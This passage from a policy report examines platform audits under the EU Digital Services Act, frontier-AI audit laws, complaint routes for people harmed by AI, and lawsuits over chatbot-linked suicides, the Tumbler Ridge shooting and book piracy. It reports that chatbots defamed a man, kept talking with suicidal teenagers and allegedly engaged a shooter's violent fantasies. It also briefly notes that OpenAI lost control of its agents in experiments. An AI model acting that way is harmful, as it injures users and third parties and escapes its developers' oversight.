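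The consultancy FTI, which audited X, did not follow this advice. Although X was also under investigation, FTI concluded that the company had failed to assess how its recommendation system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but could not produce it.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the investigation, uncertainty about the law and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For 2025 it hired another firm, BDO, which belongs to the coalition and gave no conclusion on duties under investigation. Albert is right to find the timing of the change conspicuous, since only one other service, AliExpress, changed auditor that year. The act does allow such changes, and regular rotation can protect independence.

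Auditors also differ on smaller duties, such as the duty to let influencers declare paid content. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* found that all eight platforms it compared passed, although their auditors understood this duty differently and tested it with varying rigour. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) likewise found significant problems in how auditors verified the transparency practices of 19 platforms and search engines. A "positive" may therefore mean different things depending on the audit firm.

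### Whether regulators agreed with the auditors

The best test of an audit would be to compare it with a regulator's later findings, but there are few cases to compare. By KPMG's count for the 2025 round, the Commission had sent 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations, of which it had concluded three, two with binding commitments and one with a fine.

In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million over transparency. It had not yet ruled on the systemic risk duties that FTI said X had failed to meet. FTI and the Commission had the same concerns, but the Commission makes its own legal findings, and there is no evidence that FTI's report influenced them.

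AliExpress's 2024 audit reflects less well on auditors, because the auditor gave no opinion on how the company handled systemic risks, which include the spread of illegal products. The Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). The audit did not contradict the Commission, but someone relying on it would have learned nothing about one of the platform's most serious problems. If auditors give no opinion on matters the Commission is investigating, nobody can find out how good their judgement is.

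EU officials had called for age checks across Pornhub, but the company refused, arguing that checks would push people to less safe sites and put adult users' privacy at risk. The auditor, FTI, agreed with the officials, rejecting the company's argument and rating Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub has still not introduced the checks.

The most visible changes in companies' own reports have also been on child safety. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, and most companies now compare their procedures with them. Snapchat, for example, added the recruitment of children into crime to its list of risks. But Liberties, a civil liberties organisation, found no meaningful improvement between the 2024 and 2025 reports on threats to elections and civic debate. This suggests that specific guidance from a regulator has more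 effect than an annual audit against a vague duty, although public pressure over child safety was also unusually strong.

### What carries over to frontier developers

New York's worst problem, uncertainty about who the law covers, should mostly disappear when audits apply to frontier AI developers. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and thresholds for revenue and computing power leave less room for argument than a rule about how much weight an employer gives to a score. If one of these companies failed to publish an audit, journalists would notice within days. Similarly, KPMG could identify Temu and XNXX as the only two services designated under the Digital Services Act that had published no audit by December 2025.

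The same problem could arise with AI developers' internal models. If a developer reports nothing about such models, the public can't tell whether it has none or has failed to disclose them, unless an auditor has checked its computing use.

A frontier developer has its own models and logs, and SB 315 entitles its auditor to whatever is reasonably necessary, so access should be easier in this respect than in New York. Most employers there rent their tools, so neither they nor their auditors can normally examine the vendor's model or training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules leave auditors to work out how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

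Frontier models are much harder to test than hiring tools. An auditor of a hiring tool can apply simple arithmetic to thousands of past decisions, but there is no such record of catastrophes for frontier models, so their auditors have to rely on tests of what a model might do. There is no agreed equivalent of the impact ratio for these tests, and New York's experience shows that even an exact measure achieves little without a threshold at which the company has to act.

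SB 315 is closer to the platform audits on this point, since auditors will check developers against frameworks that the developers wrote themselves. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) found that some platforms had defined their own benchmarks for compliance. A company that describes its own risks can also describe them in a way that suits it. Scott and Jahangir report that X is under investigation over sexual images made with its chatbot, Grok, but that its 2026 risk assessment treats such images mostly as something people make elsewhere. An auditor who checks only that each listed risk has a response would not object to that description.

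X's change of auditor is probably the most worrying precedent. A frontier developer in Illinois could also switch auditors after a critical report. With so few qualified auditors, each would have reason to avoid a reputation for being difficult. Publicity may not prevent such switches, because researchers spotted X's immediately and X still kept its new auditor. If the state assigned the evaluators, as California's AB 1 proposes, a developer could not respond to criticism by switching auditors.

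Auditors of AI developers could also stay silent on matters under investigation, as platform auditors have. California is suing OpenAI, and the Commission is questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic. SB 315 requires an auditor to state whether the developer has substantially complied, which leaves less room for silence than platform auditors have taken. But an auditor worried about liability could still word the detailed findings so narrowly that they reveal little about the matters in dispute.

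Enforcement should be easier for frontier AI than for hiring, since an official can read half a dozen reports a year, but judging the reports is harder than reading them. New York's agency had 32 published audits to review and missed almost all the problems that the Comptroller's staff later flagged. The independent body that Brundage and colleagues want to inspect auditors could help by re-examining some audits every year. The Comptroller's review is the strongest evidence from either law that such checks are worth paying for, because without it the city's figure of one problem in 32 companies would have gone uncorrected.

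OpenAI will soon go through a platform audit. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in August 2026, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*. The first audit report on ChatGPT is unlikely to appear before late 2027, judging by how long earlier services took. It should show how an auditor handles a chatbot's risks to users, such as harm to mental health, but it will cover ChatGPT as a search service, not the experiments in which OpenAI lost control of its agents.

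## Complaint mechanisms for people harmed by AI

The platform audit of ChatGPT will assess the service's risks to users in general. It won't help people the chatbot has already harmed, such as Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who it falsely said had been convicted of murdering two of his sons. According to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*, the chatbot got his home town and the genders of his children right, so the story could have seemed credible to someone who knew him slightly.

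In March 2025 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, complained to Norway's data protection authority on Holmen's behalf. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) accuses OpenAI of breaking the accuracy rule in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. noyb argues that OpenAI's notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes does not excuse falsehoods this serious. OpenAI replied that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT and that it had since added web search.

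### Three routes to a remedy

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) describe three kinds of route for people in Holmen's position:

- Courts can order a company to pay damages or change what it does.
- State bodies outside the courts include data protection authorities, ombudsmen and the National Contact Points. Some can impose fines, while others can only mediate.
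- Companies and industry bodies run their own mechanisms, which range from an online form to an independent panel.

Even well-funded courts could not deal with every complaint, and not everyone who has been harmed wants a lawsuit, according to the UN commentary in Shift's *Pillar 3*. The UN human rights office's (OHCHR) B-Tech project applies the principles to technology companies. Its *Access to remedy and the technology sector* (2021) explains, in the instalment on "remedy ecosystems", that the routes to remedy depend on one another and on many different organisations. In a case like Holmen's, the company could block the false statement within days, a regulator could check whether the same fault affected other people, and a court could award damages.

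Principle 31 lists eight criteria for an effective mechanism outside the courts. The eighth applies only to mechanisms that companies run or take part in.

| Criterion | What the UN asks for | What it could mean for an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | The people it serves trust it, and someone answers for its fairness. | The staff who decide complaints don't report to the team that built the product. |
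| Accessible | People know about it and get help with barriers such as language. | The form works without an account, in every language the chatbot speaks. |
| Predictable | It has a clear procedure, a time frame for each stage and known outcomes. | The company states when it will answer and whether it can correct a model or only block an output. |
| Equitable | Complainants have fair access to information, advice and expertise. | A rejected applicant can see what the system recorded about them. |
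| Transparent | It keeps the parties informed and publishes enough about its performance. | The company publishes how many complaints it received, how many it upheld and how long it took. |
| Rights-compatible | Outcomes respect international human rights. | The company doesn't settle a discrimination complaint with free credits. |
| A source of continuous learning | Lessons from complaints help prevent new ones. | Several complaints about the same fault lead to a new test of the model. |
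| Based on engagement and dialogue | The company consults likely users about the design and tries to resolve complaints by talking. | Data labellers and disabled applicants comment on the procedure before it opens. |

The criteria cover procedure much more than results. A company could answer every complaint on time, politely and in many languages, and still reject nearly all of them. OHCHR B-Tech's *Access to remedy and the technology sector* partly corrects for this by treating the people affected as the best judges of whether a remedy works. If a chatbot makes a false statement about someone, an engineer may consider the case closed once a filter stops the chatbot from mentioning that person's name. The person may find that the filter also blocks true statements about them, and may still want to know who saw the false one.

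The United Nations human rights office told the Human Rights Council in 2020 that few grievance mechanisms outside the state were working as the principles intended.

### What a stranger can ask of a developer

Customers can contact a support desk and rely on a contract. Other people usually reach a large developer through a privacy request. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic accept these requests through online forms or by email, including from people without an account. Google also has a form for legal complaints that covers its Gemini chatbot. The outcome a person can expect depends on the kind of harm.

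| Harm | Where to complain | Time for an answer | Appeal | Possible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot makes false statements about someone | The developer's privacy form or address | One month under the GDPR, which the company can extend by two | A data protection authority | Correction, a block on the output, or refusal |
| A fake image of someone appears on a platform | The platform's reporting form | No fixed number of days in EU law | The platform's complaint system, then a dispute body | Removal of the image |
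| A developer breaks its copyright commitments under the EU code | The developer's contact point for rightsholders | A "reasonable time" | None in the code | A change in the developer's practice |
| An employer's software unfairly rejects an applicant | Usually the employer | Varies | An equality or data protection authority | A fresh look at the application, if the employer agrees |

The right to request a correction is of limited use when a language model gets personal information wrong. In April 2024, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint in Austria because ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong birthday for a public figure. OpenAI had refused his request to correct or erase the data, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024). A language model produces the date from patterns spread across its weights, not from a record that someone can edit. The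 developer therefore has to block the answer, have the model look it up, or retrain the model, which may not remove the error.

A person in a fake image often can't tell which company's model produced it, so it is more practical to complain first to the platform where it appeared. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms in the United States to remove intimate fakes within 48 hours of a valid request. If anyone can identify the developer, that company can ban the customer who made the image and tighten its filters, but it can't remove copies that have already spread.

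Rightsholders have the most clearly defined channel. Signatories to the copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice must name an electronic contact point and let rightsholders, or the organisations that represent them, submit complaints. Complaints must be precise, supported by evidence and about a breach of the chapter, such as a developer's crawler ignoring a website's instruction not to copy its contents. Signatories promise to act on them diligently and not arbitrarily, unless a complaint is clearly unfounded or repeats one they have already answered.

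Signatories do not promise payment under the chapter, but rightsholders can still sue. xAI did not sign it, so it has not made these commitments. The code has no equivalent complaint procedure for people defamed by a model, so a novelist whose book a crawler copied has a clearer way to complain to a signatory than Holmen would.

Developers seem to publish little about how many requests from strangers they receive, grant or refuse. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the refusal in the birthday case was typical.

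### Why complaints about AI are hard to make

Many people never find out that they have something to complain about. Holmen saw the false story himself, but if a prospective employer had asked ChatGPT about him, he might have heard nothing more about the job. Unlike a newspaper article, which anyone can find later, a chatbot's answer appears in a private conversation and may differ the next time someone asks.

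People who know that an AI system was involved in a decision still have to show that it changed the outcome. Suppose a recruiter's software rejects 60 of 100 disabled applicants, and would have rejected 50 if it had treated them like everyone else. At least ten people lost their chance because of the software, but nobody can tell which ones. If the bias did nothing except turn ten acceptances into rejections, each of the 60 has a one in six chance of having been harmed by it. A complaints team that asked each person to prove their own case could reject all 60 complaints. Having a human recruiter review all 60 applications would be a better remedy, and might take a day or two.

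Responsibility is also divided. The employer has the applicant's file, the developer has the model, and the software company between them may have a little of both, so each can truthfully say that another company holds the missing evidence. The OECD's test of whether a company caused, contributed to or is linked to a harm would help decide each company's obligations, but an applicant would need information from all three to apply it.

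One practical answer is to make the deployer accept every complaint and pass it on where necessary. Dutch regulators published draft guidance on 30 November that partly does this. Businesses and public bodies that use chatbots with customers and citizens should make a member of staff available when the chatbot cannot help (Robinson, 2026, *Dutch regulators draft chatbot guidance*). They should also tell people that they are using a chatbot, give correct information and test the chatbot regularly. The consultation closes on 11 January 2027. The guidance would help a customer misinformed by a bank's chatbot, but not someone assessed by the bank's model without their knowledge.

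### The record of the National Contact Points

The National Contact Points handle complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises. Each of the 52 countries that have adopted the guidelines has one, and they have 25 years of experience with cases in which companies dispute their responsibility. A contact point first decides whether a complaint deserves further examination, then offers to help the two sides reach an agreement, and finally publishes a statement, which may include recommendations. Some also determine whether the company broke the guidelines.

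Accountability Console's *A guide to National Contact Points (NCPs) for the OECD Guidelines* explains that people who complain to a contact point must identify themselves, provide credible evidence and show a link between the company and the harm. They can ask for confidentiality. The company can refuse to take part, and no contact point can compel it to follow the outcome.

The OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026) reports that contact points received 120 cases in 2025, more than double the previous record of 58. Individuals brought 71 per cent of them. Of the cases closed that year, contact points had accepted only 39 per cent of those from individuals, but 86 per cent of those from non-governmental organisations. The OECD suggests that individuals may struggle to build a viable case and may misunderstand what a contact point can do. For someone harmed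 by AI, an organisation's help may therefore matter more than the strength of the grievance.

Of the 56 cases closed in 2025, seven ended in agreement, and in another seven the contact point determined that the company had not observed the guidelines. The cases that went beyond the first assessment took 29 months on average, about twice the recommended time. The network had the equivalent of 93 full-time staff, and the smallest contact point had a tenth of one post. Follow-up was also weak. It was planned for 16 of the cases concluded in 2024, but contact points reported following up on recommendations in only six cases in 2025. The company had done everything recommended in two of those cases and nothing in another two, and the contact points drew no conclusion in the remaining two.

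Thirteen of the new cases concerned information and communication, a sector that includes social media and AI companies. The OECD says the contact points' role in AI cases may continue to evolve now that its due diligence guidance for AI is in place. The closest thing to an AI case with a result is an older complaint about Uber, which an international alliance of app-based transport workers made to the Dutch contact point in April 2021, partly because of how the company blocked and deactivated drivers' accounts. According to the OECD's record, both sides accepted an offer of help but could not agree on the terms for mediation.

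The contact point published its findings in May 2025, four years after the complaint. It concluded that Uber's deactivation practices did not meet the guidelines' requirements on transparency, non-discrimination and effective grievance mechanisms, particularly given the risks of algorithmic decisions and alleged racial bias. It issued non-binding recommendations to Uber.

A regulator with binding powers could do more about similar practices. Just Auto's *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m* reports that a French human rights organisation filed complaints from 171 drivers with France's data protection authority, the CNIL, and that the case then passed to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. CNIL's *Automated decisions* reports that Uber was fined nearly €825 million, partly for automatically deactivating drivers suspected of fraud.

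Uber has appealed the fine. Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the company denies ever automating permanent deactivations and calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The drivers had needed help from PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, to seek data about the decisions. The fine goes to the state, so drivers who want their lost earnings back have to claim them separately.

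Regulators can also turn an individual complaint into a general inquiry. In April 2023 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada began investigating OpenAI after one person complained that the company had used their personal information without consent. A month later the office closed that complaint and opened a broader investigation with provincial authorities. The broader investigation was probably a better use of its staff, since millions of Canadians use ChatGPT, but the person who complained no longer had a case of their own.

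OECD Watch's *Annual analysis of community and NGO-led National Contact Point complaints* (2026) concludes that contact points have contributed to remedy in many cases but perform unevenly, and that voluntary standards alone will not make companies behave responsibly. The Uber cases support this, although four years of mediation attempts and findings at least produced a public account of what the company should change.

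### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

People make far more complaints about online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, someone can report an image as illegal, and the platform has to decide what to do. If it leaves the image up, the person can use the platform's internal complaint system or go to an independent dispute body, as the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains. People whose posts or accounts a platform has restricted have the same options.

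*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in the act's first two years, and that platforms reversed about 30 per cent of them. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) presents the nearly 50 million reversals as a gain for users' rights, but they also show how many mistakes platforms had made. The reversal rate is a poor guide to decisions that nobody contested, because people are more likely to complain when they think they will win.

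Nine dispute bodies operate in eight EU countries. Most are free for users, the platforms pay for the procedure, and the bodies' decisions are not binding. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) has the largest set of recent figures. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were within its scope, and made almost 10,300 decisions.

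Users won 88 per cent of those decisions, but that figure is inflated by 7,378 cases that the Appeals Centre decided for the user by default because the platform never supplied the content. When it could review the content, the Appeals Centre disagreed with the platform 59 per cent of the time, and 63 per cent of the time when users wanted harmful content taken down. Users fared worst in disputes over account suspensions. More than 5,000 were in scope, but the Appeals Centre received the content it needed in fewer than 150.

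In The Sun (Malaysia)'s *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*, YouTube says it withheld material because the Appeals Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share user data. YouTube has since sent its first content for review, which suggests that the problem was solvable.

What happens after a dispute body's decision depends heavily on the platform. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from User Rights, a Berlin dispute body where two of the paper's authors work. TikTok handled content in line with the body's decisions in almost 90 per cent of cases, and Meta's platforms did so in about 13 per cent. Complainants ended up with what they wanted in 69 per cent of cases for TikTok and under 7 per cent for Meta.

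When User Rights forwards a complaint, the platform can immediately reverse its own decision, before User Rights rules on the case. This settled 35.8 per cent of completed cases. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2 per cent at another.

The Appeals Centre publishes enough data for a rough score against the UN's criteria, which makes it easier to assess than a developer's privacy form, whose results are not public. The verdicts below are judgements based on that data, made with the position of someone shown in a fake image in mind.

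| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Mostly met | A regulator has certified it as independent, though the platforms it judges pay for the procedure. |
| Accessible | Partly met | It is free and has forms in seven languages, but it excludes complaints about impersonation. |
| Predictable | Partly met | A decision takes 65 days on average, but the user can't know whether the platform will follow it. |
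| Equitable | Poorly met | The platform controls the evidence, and withheld it in 72 per cent of decided cases. |
| Transparent | Mostly met | It publishes detailed results but lacks consistent data on what platforms do afterwards. |
| Rights-compatible | Partly met | It considers human rights when applying a platform's rules, but can only recommend changes to content or accounts. |
| A source of continuous learning | Mostly met | It identifies recurring mistakes, such as hate speech that platforms leave up, and informs regulators. |
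| Based on engagement and dialogue | Not applicable | It is not a company's own mechanism. |

A woman whose face someone has put into a pornographic image might still be able to have her complaint considered under the platform's nudity rules. But 65 days is a long time for such an image to stay online, and if it is on Facebook or Instagram, she has little reason, based on the User Rights figures, to expect the platform to comply afterwards.

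These rights cover disputes with online platforms. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, so the designation doesn't by itself give someone defamed by the chatbot access to a dispute body. BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI will have to assess and reduce risks to users' well-being and to fundamental rights, and Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* gives January 2027 as the deadline. A good complaints procedure could be one way to reduce those risks, but OpenAI could choose others instead.

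### Whether company mechanisms keep people out of court

Human rights lawyers have long worried that a company's complaints office will replace the courts instead of adding to them. *UNGPs Grievance mechanisms and remediation* calls this "privatising justice" and says governments must still pursue companies involved in abuses. The company writes the rules, holds the evidence and decides how much compensation to offer for its own mistakes. Angelini's *Operational-level Grievance Mechanisms* notes that most company mechanisms involve no government oversight, although some bring in third parties to make them fairer.

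This could also happen with AI. In a fictional example, the company behind the recruitment software writes to the 60 rejected applicants, apologises and offers each €300 in return for a promise not to sue. Most accept, because €300 is better than nothing and none of them knows about the other 59. The company pays at most €18,000, and the pattern that would have shown discrimination stays in its files.

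The first argument for company mechanisms is that the alternatives are slow. OHCHR B-Tech's *Designing and implementing effective company-based grievance mechanisms* (2021) argues that a company that responds directly and with empathy will often provide the quickest and most efficient remedy. This is hard to dispute when a chatbot makes a false statement, because only the developer can block the output, and Holmen would have gained more from a block the same afternoon than from a ruling years later. Complaining to the company also costs little, which matters when the harm is too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

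Complaints can also reveal problems that a company's tests have missed. The Appeals Centre relied on complaints from thousands of people to find that platforms had wrongly left up 70 per cent of the alleged hate speech it reviewed. A developer that sorted its complaints by model and type of error could find similar patterns before a regulator did. But the developer gets most of the benefit unless it publishes what it finds.

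How well these arguments hold depends on what the person is asking for. Blocking a falsehood, removing an image or rereading an application costs the company little and gives it few reasons to resist, so its own staff can reasonably decide such requests. When someone asks for a year's lost wages, the company is deciding what it owes, so an outsider should make the decision or at least be able to overturn it.

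The Guiding Principles say that company mechanisms should not block access to courts or other bodies. For an AI developer, this would mean paying for small harms without requiring people to give up the right to sue, telling complainants where else they can go, and publishing complaint totals so they can see that others have complained too. The time limit for a lawsuit can keep running while the company considers a complaint, so someone may lose the right to sue because of a slow reply, even if the company did not intend this. A developer can avoid this by agreeing in writing not to count the time spent on the complaint toward the limit.

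## Redress through courts and statutory rights

A court can order a developer to pay damages, which neither a National Contact Point nor an online dispute body can do. No court seems to have done so yet over a death or injury linked to a chatbot. The families who have received money got it by settling, and most of the other cases are at an early stage.

### Deaths and injuries linked to chatbots

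Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, counted more than 30 American lawsuits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harm suffered or caused by chatbot users. Plaintiffs filed another 30 on 2 September 2026. Most of the cases concern ChatGPT.

The plaintiffs rely mainly on law that predates chatbots. To prove negligence, they have to show that the company breached a duty of care and that the breach caused the harm. Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a dangerous design or a missing warning even if it wasn't careless. Many plaintiffs also allege deceptive trade practices, based on what the company told the public about safety. Causation will probably be the hardest element to prove, because a suicide usually has several causes and the company can point to the others.

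The best-known case is Raine v. OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued in August 2025 after he died by suicide. He had been talking with ChatGPT for months. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, says the complaint alleges that OpenAI's own monitoring repeatedly flagged his messages but the company did not meaningfully intervene. The parents later added an allegation that OpenAI had relaxed its rules on conversations about suicide in the year before his death.

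OpenAI denies responsibility. It says ChatGPT repeatedly refused to answer his questions about self-harm and directed him to crisis lines or people he trusted more than 100 times, according to a passage that AEI quotes. Both sides could be right about what happened, because a chatbot can recommend help 100 times and still continue a conversation it should have ended. A jury would have to decide whether OpenAI had done enough.

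A California court has coordinated the Raine case with similar cases in which plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). There were twelve cases in February and about two dozen by July, when plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. The litigation could last for years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

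Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, and Google in Florida after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024. The companies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She let most of the case continue, without deciding whether Garcia's claims were true. That suit and others against Character.AI have since ended.

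In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, Texas and New York. Fortune (2026) reports that they did not disclose the terms and that the filings contain no admission of liability. The settlements covered only those families and created no fund for anyone else, according to *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*. They also ended the case before an appeals court could rule on the speech question, so other families gained no binding precedent.

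### The suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Survivors, bereaved families, the school district and the province are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California, and OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026).

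These suits are unusual because they concern a decision by OpenAI's staff as well as the chatbot's answers. The table draws on McIntyre, Bond and two later accounts, The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). No court has made findings on any of the allegations.

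| Subject | What OpenAI has confirmed | What plaintiffs allege | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first account | It banned the account in June 2025 and did not tell the police. | Staff who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting Canadian police. | The threat did not meet its threshold for telling the police. |
| Who decided | Its investigators and lawyers report to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. | The public relations side of the company, under Chris Lehane, overruled the reviewers, and Altman ratified this. | Lehane had no part in the decision, and public relations played no role. |
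| The second account | The user opened another account, which remained active. | OpenAI failed to keep a dangerous user out. | It did not know about this account until after the shooting. |
| The chatbot's answers | The conversations took place. | ChatGPT engaged with the user's violent fantasies. | ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 prompts and recommended professional help more than 500 times. |

OpenAI's stated rule is to notify the police when a conversation indicates an "imminent and credible risk" to others. The plaintiffs allege that reviewers thought this case was serious enough to report, but were overruled by someone with other priorities. OpenAI says the people responsible applied the threshold, and Altman has since apologised for their decision. Neither side mentions a review by anyone independent of management, such as the internal auditors in the three lines model.

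OpenAI's main defence is that it had no duty to warn anyone. One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California precedent that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten, and argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. The comparison is imperfect, since a therapist knows each patient and OpenAI has more than a billion users. But it is more persuasive in this case than for most users, because employees had allegedly read the conversations.

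OpenAI made a similar argument over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known the gunman's plans, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is harder to make about a user whose account OpenAI had already banned.

OpenAI also wants conversations with chatbots to have the same First Amendment protection as books and video games. Even if a court agreed, this would not obviously defeat the claim that staff should have called the police, because that claim is about the staff's conduct rather than ChatGPT's output.

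The location of the trial may affect compensation as much as any of these arguments. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI says the cases belong in British Columbia because the witnesses and records are there. The plaintiffs reply that nearly everyone who reviewed the account was based in California, and that under British Columbia's wrongful death rules some families could recover little more than funeral costs.

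On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep all the shooter's conversations out of public filings, allowing redactions only for practical guidance on weapons and third parties' names. The parties still have to negotiate over the complete logs. The ruling lets outsiders compare at least some of the conversations with each side's description of them, but it doesn't decide who was at fault.

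British Columbia Premier David Eby said OpenAI had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

State governments are also suing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits that attorneys general filed on 14 October, mainly accusing OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. A state can obtain penalties and product changes that one family might not, but winning its case does not necessarily compensate the family.

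### How the authors' settlement with Anthropic pays people

The largest compensation scheme so far is for copyright. In Bartz v. Anthropic, three writers sued over books that the company had downloaded from pirate libraries. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) reports that the settlement received final approval in July 2026.

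The scheme pays about $3,000 per work before lawyers' fees and costs. It covers roughly 482,000 works, and a work had to meet all of these conditions:

- It was in one of two pirate collections, Library Genesis or Pirate Library Mirror, that Anthropic had downloaded.
- It had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number.
- Its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication.

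Owners could search a public list for their books and file a claim with an administrator. For most trade books, the author and publisher each receive half unless they agreed otherwise. Educational publishers use a wider range of contracts, so claimants for those books had to state their own shares. Anthropic pays in four instalments over two years, and unclaimed money does not go back to the company. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files.

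This worked because the harm was easy to count. The files showed which books Anthropic had taken, and authors did not have to prove lost sales. American copyright law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per registered work, so a trial could have cost Anthropic far more than $1.5 billion. By contrast, each family suing over a death linked to a chatbot has to prove what caused it. A flat payment could work for the 60 disabled applicants whom the fictional recruitment software rejected, since nobody would need to establish which ten had lost a job because of it.

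The settlement's conditions excluded many people. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books, many of them duplicates, and writers outside the United States often don't register their books there. Authors whose books Anthropic had bought and scanned got nothing for that use, because the judge had ruled it lawful. The settlement covers only past conduct, and authors kept any claims over Claude's output.

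Some writers wanted more than the scheme would pay. The journalist John Carreyrou and others sued Anthropic and five other companies together, but a judge ruled that they must bring separate suits, according to Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*. This makes it more expensive for a few authors to proceed without the others.

### Who can sue under the frontier laws

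People harmed by a model cannot sue under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. Officials enforce the developer's duties and can seek penalties, but these do not compensate the people harmed. SB 53 does let safety staff sue over retaliation.

All three laws leave other claims open, and a published framework may help with those. If a developer promised to test every model and skipped one, a plaintiff could present the promise as evidence of what the company itself considered reasonable. Someone who lost money might also sue under California's unfair competition law, which sometimes lets private plaintiffs rely on breaches of laws that give them no right to sue. Nobody seems to have tried this with SB 53, and a successful plaintiff would get money returned at most, not damages for an injury.

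Two California laws strengthen people's ability to sue AI companies. Since January 2026, SB 243 has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. AB 316 prevents a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing that it is not liable because the system acted autonomously.

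Rejected job applicants can rely on discrimination law, where liability rules are already well established, according to *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI*. In Mobley v. Workday, a federal judge in California allowed an applicant to sue a company that sells hiring software, on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers. People shown in fake sexual images are also trying to hold the developer liable. xAI failed to pause a proposed class action by women over images made with Grok, or to move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

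### Complaints and explanations under the EU AI Act

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the act can complain to a national market surveillance authority. The complainant does not have to be the person harmed, so a charity could complain about recruitment software.

The authority must take the complaint into account, but the act does not guarantee an investigation, a decision or compensation. The GDPR gives complainants stronger rights. Norway's data protection authority has to investigate Holmen's complaint about ChatGPT to an appropriate extent, and he can go to court if the authority fails to deal with it. People can also claim compensation, including for distress.

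Article 85 is even weaker for general-purpose models. Only the European Commission can enforce the rules for these models, and the act gives a formal right to complain to the Commission's AI Office only to companies that build on someone else's model. Members of the public can use the office's complaint channel, but the act does not specify how the office must respond.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer makes a decision based on the output of a high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems used for critical infrastructure are exempt.

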